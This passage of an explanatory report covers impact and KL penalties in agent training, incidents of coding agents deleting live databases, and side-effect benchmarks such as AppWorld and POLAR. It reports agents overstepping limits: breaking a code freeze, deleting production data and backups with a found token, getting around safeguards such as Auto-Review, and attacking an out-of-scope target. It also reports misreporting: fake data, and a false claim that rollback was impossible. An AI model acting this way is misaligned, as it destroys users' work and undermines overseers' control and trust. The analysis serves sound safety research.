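| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat assistant | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

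Every penalty was far better than none. But in the glucose and pandemic simulations, the agent with the penalty on actions performed little better than the base policy. As in the relative reachability experiments, the results are for the best weight the researchers found for each penalty, judged by the true reward.

The two KL columns match for the chat assistant because the two penalties are mathematically the same in that case. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for any world without chance events in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text has this property, which is also why relative reachability could not distinguish "yes" from "no". A developer of a plain chat assistant therefore gains nothing by moving the KL penalty from actions to states.

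Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once language models use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the whole transcript, including tool output, the probability of each tool response is the same for both models and cancels out, so the penalties remain equal. They differ if the designer defines the state as something that can recur, such as the contents of a folder.

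A penalty on the states of a folder would be much closer to an impact penalty, but it would still measure how unusual a state is for the reference model. If the reference model often leaves folders empty, an unusual folder name could receive a larger penalty than an empty folder.

### Later recipes for reasoning models and agents

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. The next year, several developers published training recipes without one. Most of these were for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

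*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its developers dropped the KL term because a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from where it started. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. This removes much of the original reason for the penalty, because the model has no learned score to exploit.

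The model scored 50 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 for an earlier DeepSeek model of the same size that had trained for twice as many steps. However, the developers reported the gains from five other changes but not from dropping the KL term. They also kept a limit on how far each update can move the model from its previous version. This limit makes training more stable, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

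*UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO* in removing the KL term. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, keeps it in the formula but sets its weight to 0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because the model in training and the reference model did not both fit into the memory of two graphics processors.

Other developers kept the penalty but changed how it works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) moved it out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. Subtracting the penalty from the reward at each token can give longer replies a larger total penalty, which may discourage the long answers that reasoning requires. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the estimate of the divergence, because the earlier estimate could make training unstable when a token had become much less likely than under the reference model. It also varies the penalty's weight by subject,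 and reports that a weak penalty or none at all could work better for mathematics.

The penalty also remains in some methods for training agents and in training on human preferences. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which studies agents that call tools too often, includes it in the training objective. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation still compares the model with a frozen reference model, and a fixed weight sets how much the distance between them counts.

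*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference model with a more recent copy worked better than either a constant penalty or one that weakens over time. This may improve the reward, but it also means the baseline moves with the model. After several replacements, the model can be far from where it began even if its divergence from the current reference is small.

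*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) contradicts the advice of Cohen and colleagues by relaxing the penalty wherever the pretrained model is uncertain, so that the model in training can explore more freely. This beat the standard penalty on addition problems, where a wrong answer does no damage. But if an agent has access to someone's files, Cohen and colleagues would have it stop and ask when the pretrained model is uncertain.

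These recipes come mainly from developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* says that the makers of leading reasoning models conceal key details, so outsiders can't tell how common the KL penalty still is in those models. Developers who explain why they weakened or dropped it cite performance, stability, reply length or memory, but not side effects. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trains reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. For agent tasks, the reward combines a rule-based check of the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. An agent that deletes a file along the way loses reward for it only if the outcome rule checks for that file.

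## Coding agents that delete data

Alexander Turner, who devised AUP, has come to doubt that capable agents will cause side effects for the reason he once feared. He worked on impact measures from spring 2018 to June 2022. In October 2024, as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, he wrote a retrospective on that work for his website, TurnTrout. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything.

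### Turner looks back

Turner wrote that AI had taken a different path than he imagined between 2018 and 2021. He had expected very capable systems to take longer and to come through real-world robots and deep reinforcement learning. Instead, AI systems learned language and, with it, concepts that people share, which he considered a much friendlier development.

He now found the vase examples "quaint". He found it hard to imagine that a robot running on a language model, knowing its owner wants a clean room, would take the request so literally that it broke vases to finish sooner. He could easily imagine a robot that is not yet competent enough breaking vases by accident because it mispredicts what its actions will do.

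Turner still wanted agents to check with him before doing anything with a large impact. He thought AUP might help train this behaviour if developers combined it with value heads, small additions to a language model that estimate future reward. He added that perhaps you just ask the agent to check in with you, "and it does, and everything is fine."

Turner has also disowned an assumption in his old work, that reward functions specify goals. One of his early posts on AUP now opens with a note in which he calls this a misconception. In many cases, the reward only determines how much each training example changes the network. The trained network tends to behave in certain ways, which may not include seeking reward. Turner has similar regrets about his papers on power-seeking, and he sometimes imagines retracting one of them so that it stops misleading people about what reinforcement learning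 produces.

This correction only partly weakens the case for impact penalties. The 2019 AUP agents that planned ahead did pursue the penalised score. For an agent that learns by trial and error, a badly written reward can still do harm. Suppose a coding agent in training happens to delete a test that its program fails, and the remaining tests pass. The reward then makes such deletions more likely, whatever the agent's goals are, and a penalty on deletions would make them less likely in the same way. But there is little reason to expect the trained agent to look for new ways to keep its impact low in situations unlike those in training. For the same reason, it may not look for loopholes, such as building a helper that escapes the penalty.

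### Knowledge, disposition and prediction

Turner's remarks about the vase touch on three separate claims about an agent that runs on a language model:

- Knowledge: the model knows what people would count as damage.
- Disposition: the agent avoids damage when it knows that an action would cause it.
- Prediction: the agent correctly foresees what its actions will do.

Turner is confident of the first two and doubts the third, at least for early robots. But knowledge doesn't guarantee the right disposition, since the robot in the original vase example may also understand exactly what it is about to break.

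Each failure needs a different remedy. Relative reachability and AUP were attractive partly because they didn't require the agent to have information about what people value, and a model that already has this information needs them less. If the agent's disposition is wrong, a developer has to train the agent differently, and an impact penalty is one way to do that. If the agent mispredicts the effects of its actions, a penalty computed from those predictions will also be wrong.

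A researcher could test the claims separately. To test knowledge, they could ask the model whether deleting customer records counts as damage. To test disposition, they could truthfully tell an agent that a command will delete such records and see whether it runs the command anyway. To test prediction, they could ask the model what a command will do and compare the answer with the result.

Incidents on live systems provide weaker evidence. Each happens only once, and often the only account of why the agent acted is the one it wrote afterwards, when an angry user demanded an explanation. A language model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may be plausible without describing the actual cause.

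### The Replit database

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. He was enthusiastic at first, but then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

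Lemkin had announced a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent also had a file of standing instructions, replit.md. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that this file required the agent to show each change and get explicit permission before making it. SaaStr, which published Lemkin's side of the story, counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

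On the ninth day, the agent told Lemkin that the database appeared empty. When he questioned it, it wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without his permission. This command changes the structure of a database to match the program's code. *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, published by 80 Level, quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database, and had expected the command to be safe because a database tool reported "No changes detected".

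The database had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin said the data was real but the app was only a demonstration, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database, and he called this unacceptable.

There are good reasons to doubt the agent's explanation. It wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been using Replit for nine days. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. The order of events is also odd. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, the command it ran next can't have emptied it. Either an earlier command did the damage or the database only seemed empty.

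The main problem was probably not that the agent failed to understand the harm. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that when Lemkin asked the agent to rate what it had done, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. Damage is easier to recognise after an accusation than before the act, but nothing in the case suggests that the model thought customer records were worthless.

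If the agent really did predict that the command would be safe, it was wrong. Replit's design made this mistake more likely because the service used one database for previews, testing and live use, which Lemkin had not expected either.

But a wrong prediction can't explain the deletion by itself, because the instructions prohibited all changes without permission, including safe ones. An agent that reliably followed them would have asked first, and its mistake about the command would have done no damage. On July 20, Lemkin tried to freeze the code again, and the agent broke the freeze in their first exchange of the day.

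Lemkin had already tried what Turner suggested, and it failed. The model was Claude 4 Sonnet, which Lemkin apparently chose over Opus 4 for cost and performance. A more capable model might have followed the instructions better.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a more recent and more capable model also deleted data at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who were arriving to pick up a car.

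*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version. The agent found a token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the user's Railway account, and the agent used it to delete the volume, the storage that held the database. According to Abdelwahab, nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and it did so to fix an unrelated problem. Railway has an interest in how people see the incident, but this part of the account matches what the agent wrote afterwards.

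Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports instead that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". The article also quotes a statement in which the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a volume in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, would affect only staging. It said it hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume and hadn't read Railway's documentation.

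If the statement is accurate, the agent's disposition to act on a guess was as much a failure as its wrong prediction. Suppose that asking the user takes one minute and that a mistaken deletion destroys 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of work, as it did for Lemkin. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 6,000. Someone who cared about the data and knew they were guessing would have asked, however confident they felt.

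PocketOS's agent also had a rule in its system prompt (the standing instructions for the model) that prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover a request to delete a storage volume. The agent wrote afterwards that deleting the volume was far worse than the actions the rule mentioned, so it could apply the rule's purpose after the deletion.

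Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2017 that a list of prohibited harms must grow with a system's power. A list about git covers little of what an agent can do when it can use any password it finds on a computer. Lemkin's instructions instead prohibited all changes without permission. That rule has no gaps, but an agent that obeys it can't do much work without supervision.

Other incidents look more like plain misprediction. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live environment for a test environment and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled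 Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that leads to another folder elsewhere on the disk, so a program that empties the first can delete the contents of the second. This incident is about as close as a coding agent comes to the clumsy robot that Turner had in mind.

An impact penalty might not have helped in such cases. If an agent believes it is deleting a test copy, it predicts a small deviation from the baseline, so a penalty based on its prediction would be small. A penalty based on the actual damage would be large, but on a live system the agent would receive it only after the data was gone. During training, however, the developer can restore the database after each attempt, so a penalty on the actual damage might teach an agent to check where a volume belongs before deleting it.

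### Telling an agent to ask first

The most direct test of Turner's suggestion involved email instead of code. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying out OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's computer. In February 2026 she told her agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", as TechBriefly (2026) reported. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

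According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, Yue's explanation is that the agent lost the instruction to wait during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the surrounding program replaces earlier parts with a summary. This summary apparently left out the instruction.

If that is what happened, the incident is little evidence of what the model knew or was disposed to do, because even a model willing to ask first would not do so after losing the request. Weeks of testing on the smaller inbox couldn't have revealed the problem if that inbox never produced enough text to need a summary. A program that blocked all deletions until Yue pressed a button would have worked regardless of what the model remembered.

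Even an agent that remembers the instruction has to decide when it applies. If an agent runs 500 commands a day and asks about each one, a user who takes a minute per question spends more than eight hours answering. Most people would soon approve everything without reading it, or turn the questions off. Turner wanted the agent to ask only before highly impactful actions, which is much better, but requires the agent to recognise them. The original purpose of his research was to work out what makes an action highly impactful.

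Emails also show a limit to the claim that language models can recognize what counts as damage. A model can predict from general knowledge of human values that people dislike losing important mail, but it can't tell from that whether a particular old message matters to Yue, because only Yue knows.

### What nobody has forbidden

In July 2026, several users reported deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model for coding and cybersecurity. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote that it had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, reported losing his whole production database. Another developer lost some files but had backups. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* cautions that these reports are not statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault, since many other things affect how an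 AI system behaves. People also tend to post about deleted databases more than about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without authorisation and described the deletions as rare mistakes made in good faith, according to *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026).

OpenAI had also warned of the risk two weeks before the release in the model's system card, a document describing how a developer tested a model. According to the card, as quoted in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), misaligned behaviour in coding work usually comes from too much eagerness to finish the task combined with too permissive a reading of the user's instructions. The model assumes that it may do anything the user has not clearly and unambiguously prohibited, so it may work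 around restrictions, carelessly take destructive actions outside its task, or mislead users about the results.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though the absolute rates remained low.

The passage in the system card is a problem for Turner's expectation that a model which understands a request would not take it too literally. GPT-5.6 may understand that people want to keep their files, but the behaviour OpenAI described amounts to treating anything the user did not forbid as permitted. Leaving the vase out of a reward function had much the same effect. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases the person giving the task has to mention everything the agent should leave alone.

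The description in the card therefore points to a failure of disposition, while a mistake made in good faith suggests a failure of prediction. Both may be true, and different users may have run into different problems. In Shumer's case, the answer may depend on whether the agent knew which folder its command would delete. The developer who has to fix the model needs to know the cause, because an agent that treats silence as permission will still delete the wrong files even if it gets better at prediction.

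### Separate databases and delayed deletion

After these incidents, the companies involved did not add a general penalty on impact. Replit and Railway changed the systems around the agent.

Replit began giving each project separate databases for development and live use, and by default the agent can reach only the development database. Replit also improved its rollback function and gave the agent access to internal documentation so that it would no longer tell users that recovery was impossible. Masad announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without it being able to change anything. SaaStr welcomed the separate databases, which would have protected the live records, but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a real code freeze, because users would still have to switch the mode off to get any work done.

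Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Requests from programs took effect immediately, and the agent at PocketOS had deleted the database with such a request. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to these requests and to backups. It had also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered his data, Tom's Hardware reported.

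These changes protect data whether the agent lacks knowledge, has a bad disposition or makes a wrong prediction, which helps when nobody can tell which of these went wrong. They also need no training and no penalty weight. But each change covers only one kind of damage on one company's system. Railway already had several safeguards against accidental deletion, and the agent bypassed them by sending its request directly to an older interface. Impact penalties were meant to also prevent damage that nobody had anticipated.

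Abdelwahab draws the more general lesson that destructive actions should be slow and recovery fast. Delays and backups can help only with damage that someone can undo, so an agent would need some way to check whether the damage would be reversible before it acts.

### Testing whether agents exceed their task

OpenAI also worked on the models themselves. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in September 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in tests that used realistic browsing and office settings. It counted data loss, unauthorised transactions, excessive access and getting around controls among these actions.

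OpenAI introduced one new test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It gave models a difficult or impossible task and measured how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* summarises a second set of results, from a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. OpenAI counted how often its checks raised a serious warning about the model's behaviour, and how often the model tried to get around Auto-Review, a safeguard in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

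| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Tried to get around Auto-Review | 5% | none |
| Serious warnings in simulated coding tasks | – | about half as many as Sol |

The 48 percent figure is for Sol without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so it overstates what users would have seen. The test situation was also designed to elicit the behavior. The rate is still high, and the improvement in Astra is large.

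The result of 0 percent is compatible with a low but real failure rate. After 300 runs without a failure, for instance, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. Much lower rates also matter for an agent in wide use, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about five failures in 54,000 tasks. OpenAI also designed this test around a failure it already knew about, so the result may not apply to other kinds of failure.

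The test for exceeding the authorised target mainly measures disposition, meaning whether a stuck model will attack something it has no permission to touch. The agent at PocketOS may have believed it was only touching the staging system, and a model could pass OpenAI's test and still make that mistake. A test of prediction would have to include misleading names, shared databases and folders that lead somewhere unexpected, and then check what the agent believed about them before it acted.

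A good result for one model doesn't guarantee one for the next. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

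## Checking which changes a tool call makes and whether they can be undone

A researcher can copy a database of orders or payments before an agent starts work, then compare the copy with the database afterward. This comparison doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did, which was hard to trust in the Replit case. An agent can also often delete a record it has added, unlike a token in a transcript. Skipping a tool call is a fairly natural no-op because it leaves the records unchanged.

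### AppWorld and collateral damage

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, is a simulated environment for testing agents. The leaderboard page *AppWorld Challenge* describes nine everyday apps containing the digital records of about 100 simulated people. Agents operate the apps by writing code that can call 457 APIs, which are commands that one program offers to another. After each task, tests check what changed in the database. The agent fails if a requested change is missing or if the tests find a change that nobody requested, which AppWorld calls collateral damage.

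In one task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026), the tests check which database tables changed, whether earlier payment requests are still there and unaltered, and whether each new request matches what that coworker owes. An agent that sends the right requests but also deletes an old one fails.

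AppWorld scores have risen a lot since 2024. The best agent on the *AppWorld Challenge* leaderboard used GPT-4o and completed 30.2 percent of the tasks in the harder of AppWorld's two test sets. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page lists 73 percent for the best of eight agents, and Wizwand's *Agentic Tool-use on AppWorld Normal*, which collects results, lists 89.3 percent for April 2026 on the normal test set. These figures cover different tasks, so they show only a rough trend. They also don't measure how much collateral damage agents cause, because an agent that never finishes and one that finishes but damages something both count as failures.

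### Who lists the permitted changes

AppWorld in effect uses the starting-state baseline, but allows the changes a task requires. Whoever writes the task decides which changes those are. Any other change to the database counts as damage by default, so a list of permitted changes can be much shorter than a list of prohibited harms.

Even a short list can have gaps. Abrich took the correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last change in each. The tests passed 39 of the 48 altered runs. In 33 of those, the repetition added no record, but in the other six it created a real duplicate, such as a fourth payment request where the task called for three. The tests matched new requests to coworkers but didn't count them. Abrich added a count, which fixed only that gap. One agent had started playing music while adding songs to a queue, and both the old and the corrected tests passed that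 run.

Tests can also fail to catch agents' own mistakes. In *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), agents continued from a point just after another agent had made an error. In AppWorld, 84 of these continuations passed the task's tests, but 40 of those 84 left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment.

The gaps also matter for training. Abrich found three reinforcement learning methods that train on a set of tasks including the work dinner and calculate the reward only from the test results, so an agent that sends the duplicate would get the full reward. Abrich suggests that the reward could include a penalty based on a comparison of the whole database, and cites Krakovna and Turner's work as the precedent, but did not train an agent this way.

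Such a penalty would be practical for tasks written in advance with a correct solution. When a user asks an agent to tidy up a calendar, nobody has specified which appointments it may delete. Either the user has to list the permitted changes, which users would usually rather not do, or the agent has to, even though the comparison was supposed to check the agent's judgement.

The starting-state baseline still attributes other people's changes to the agent. If a customer places an order while an agent is working on a live shop, a comparison with the earlier copy counts the order as the agent's doing. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found the reverse problem in a small database. After an agent had created a table, someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database match its starting state, so the comparison missed the loss of the other person's row.

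### What the records leave out

Sending an email adds a message to a mailbox. If the agent deletes that message, the records match the starting state again, but the recipient has still read the email. Copying customer records into a chat leaks them without changing the database. The plan for *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) included counting protected records that agents revealed in their output, but the scoring program never included this measure.

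*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks, such as returns and insurance claims, and compares the final database with a target state. This comparison catches duplicate tickets and changes to unrelated records. Separate checks cover requirements that can't be verified from the database.

Comparing records also doesn't show how serious a change is. A deleted row may be in last night's backup, or it may have been the only copy. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* therefore tries to repair the damage before scoring it. The researchers plant marked records in a database, let an agent work on it, and then run the database's own recovery procedure. The main score counts only the unwarranted losses that remain. This is a good measure for an experiment, but on a live system someone has to judge before the agent acts whether recovery will be possible.

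### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Several papers from 2026 make that judgement by giving each kind of action a label. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, were interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes according to what it costs to adapt when an earlier action conflicts with the new request:

| Class | Example | Cost of a conflict |
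|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of undoing it |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee | An unavoidable compensation cost |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully satisfy the new request |

A travel booking illustrates what Zhai and colleagues call the irreversibility cost principle. Suppose an agent has looked up flights to Rome, created an itinerary file and booked a ticket with a $40 cancellation fee, and the user then decides to go to Milan instead. The search leaves nothing to undo and the file is easy to delete, but no planning method can avoid the $40 fee once the agent has booked the ticket.

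The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so the principle is more a bookkeeping method than a discovery about agents. Zhai and colleagues also use "idempotent" in a narrower sense than usual, for actions that change nothing. The word normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that definition, so only the narrower sense justifies a cost of zero.

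One experiment tested a method that goes back only as far as the first costly action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated and came with labels, so the experiment shows that good labels are useful, but not how to get them.

Waghmare and Sufi give more attention to that question. They sort tool calls into classes from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, for deliberate disclosure to outsiders and any call the program doesn't recognise. R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 allows a limited difference that the user accepts. For exact restoration, a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on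 the change.

A private file with a saved copy can meet all three conditions. An audit log may meet only the first, because it can show what an agent overwrote without giving anyone the right to restore it. A public post fails the third once someone has read it, even if there are good backups.

A call's class depends on its arguments as well as on the tool. For example, the same file-editing tool can preview a change or make it. A deployment can also lower the class of a private edit by saving a copy first, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure this way.

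### A cancelled booking under POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns labels into a score and uses it to block tool calls. A curator who knows the domain records how each tool's effects could be undone and gives each entry a confidence w between 0 and 1. Before a call runs, the program looks for a way to undo the call's effects and scores that method.

| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
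| Another tool exactly undoes the call | w |
| The call can be undone while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the call at a known loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| None: the call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| None: the call has an effect outside the system, such as a message | 0 |

A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no way to undo the call completely.

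Suppose a customer wants to cancel a $200 flight and the airline refunds $180. The agent could book the same flight again, but the new booking would have a different reservation number, so Kang and colleagues count rebooking as compensation instead of an exact inverse. The airline keeps a tenth of the fare, so the loss is 0.1. If the curator's confidence is 0.95, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, and the program allows the cancellation. With a $150 refund, the loss is 0.25 and the score falls to about 0.71, so the program refuses. Even with the $180 refund, if the agent also sends a confirmation email in the same sequence, the whole sequence scores 0 because the email scores 0.

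This example makes POLAR look more precise than it is. The curator sets the size of each type of loss in advance, and the program doesn't look up what this customer would get back. To separate the $180 refund from the $150 one, the curator would have to define two types of loss and a rule for telling them apart. In the experiments, cancellations were among the calls POLAR blocked most often in the airline tasks, because the program found no acceptable way to undo them.

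Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks with a simulated customer. They used six models in three domains and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and method. One comparison method, adapted from the InferAct system, had a second language model judge each call. Another, saga_lite, used a register of compensating actions. The table gives the mean task reward for some of the combinations.

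| Model and domain | No safeguard | InferAct | saga_lite | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.291 | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.440 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3 8B, telecom | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.157 | 0.068 |
| gpt-oss-120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.401 | 0.211 | 0.213 |

POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline tasks, it raised the reward by 0.11 to 0.18 points for the four weaker models and lowered it for the two stronger ones. The reward measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, so none of these figures measures how much harm POLAR prevented.

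Another test makes even the airline gains hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline domain has none, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak model that often changes the wrong thing probably scores better when it can't change anything. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown POLAR to be better than a simple program that blocks conservatively.

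### Labels in tool descriptions

POLAR keeps its labels in a separate program, and the model never has to interpret them. A simpler approach would be to tell the model which tools are dangerous. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools, lets providers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world (in contact with things outside the system).

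These marks are only advisory "hints" in the specification, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that under it, users should not trust the marks unless they trust the provider. The "destructive" mark therefore doesn't stop an agent from calling the tool unless the developer of the surrounding program makes it do so.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether a small model can learn to act on such labels. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks with 18 office tools for email, calendars and to-do lists. They instructed it to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 such tasks; after training, it made almost none.

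Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the model in an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen, where destructive calls spend or refund money or cancel orders. In 547 tasks, the untrained model made 7 such calls without confirmation, and the trained model made 24. The trained model had apparently learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of the office tools. So they trained another version with descriptions that stated each tool's effect, and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples. This version made 19 unconfirmed calls, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 24 and was still worse than the untrained model.

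The share of purchase tasks completed correctly rose from 32 to 50 percent. Kovalenko and Redchych thought the training examples might need many more names for the same kinds of tool. Larger models may also make better use of the labels, but this experiment didn't test that.

### What remains of relative reachability

The practice of labelling actions by reversibility comes partly from research on impact penalties and partly from an older idea in database engineering. Waghmare and Sufi, Kovalenko and Redchych, and Dokme and colleagues all cite the relative reachability penalty. The POLAR paper doesn't cite it, and draws instead on research on automated planning, on learned measures of reversibility and on the saga pattern, a 1987 method in which database engineers pair each step of a long transaction with an action that compensates for it. Zhai and colleagues also trace their four classes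 to sagas.

The papers still treat damage as worse when nobody can undo it. But their labels are closer to unreachability, the simpler measure that Krakovna and colleagues rejected, than to relative reachability, because a label records only whether the agent can return to the state before the call. POLAR's score is 0, the worst possible, whether a sequence contains one irreversible call or ten, just as the unreachability penalty doesn't increase after the first broken vase. This matters less in POLAR because the program refuses the first such call. If a user approves it anyway, a small irreversible action and a disaster get the same score.

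The larger change is that a person now declares whether a tool's effects can be undone, which the agent used to compute. A label takes a line or two per tool, whereas reachability needed a number for every pair of states. But the label has to cover every situation in which an agent may use the tool, while reachability depends on the agent's current state. POLAR's conditions and Waghmare and Sufi's argument rules restore some of this dependence on state, but only for cases that the person writing them has thought of.

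Both approaches also leave open whether the agent would manage the recovery. Reachability assumes the best possible policy, and labeling a change as reversible assumes that someone will undo it. Dokme and colleagues tested separately whether errors could be fixed and whether models would fix them. They showed that 57 of their 129 errors could be fixed by executing a fix, proved from the environment's code that 15 could not, and left 57 as unknown. The best of the 12 models completed only 16 percent of recoveries without help and 27 percent with repair instructions. Twelve of the 57 fixable errors were not fixed by any model under any condition.

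### Wrong labels, small steps and wanted losses

People disagree about how to label even common actions. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Kovalenko and Redchych call it destructive, POLAR gives it a score of 0, and Waghmare and Sufi put it in their highest class if it delivers content to outsiders. Under Zhai and colleagues' scheme, an agent that asks permission only for irreversible actions would send the email without asking.

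Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were more cautious. This suggests that the definitions still leave a lot to judgement, but it is not an error rate, because the two sets of ratings were not independent and some of the new ones were wrong too. They had also classed saving a version in Git as exactly reversible, but in their experiments the documented way of undoing it did not restore everything when the user was in the middle of merging two versions.

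Waghmare and Sufi treat every unknown call as R4, a cautious default that helps when a label is missing but not when it is wrong. The better remedy is to carry out the recovery on a copy, as Dokme and colleagues did, although this may often fail to show whether a call can be undone, as in their 57 unknown cases.

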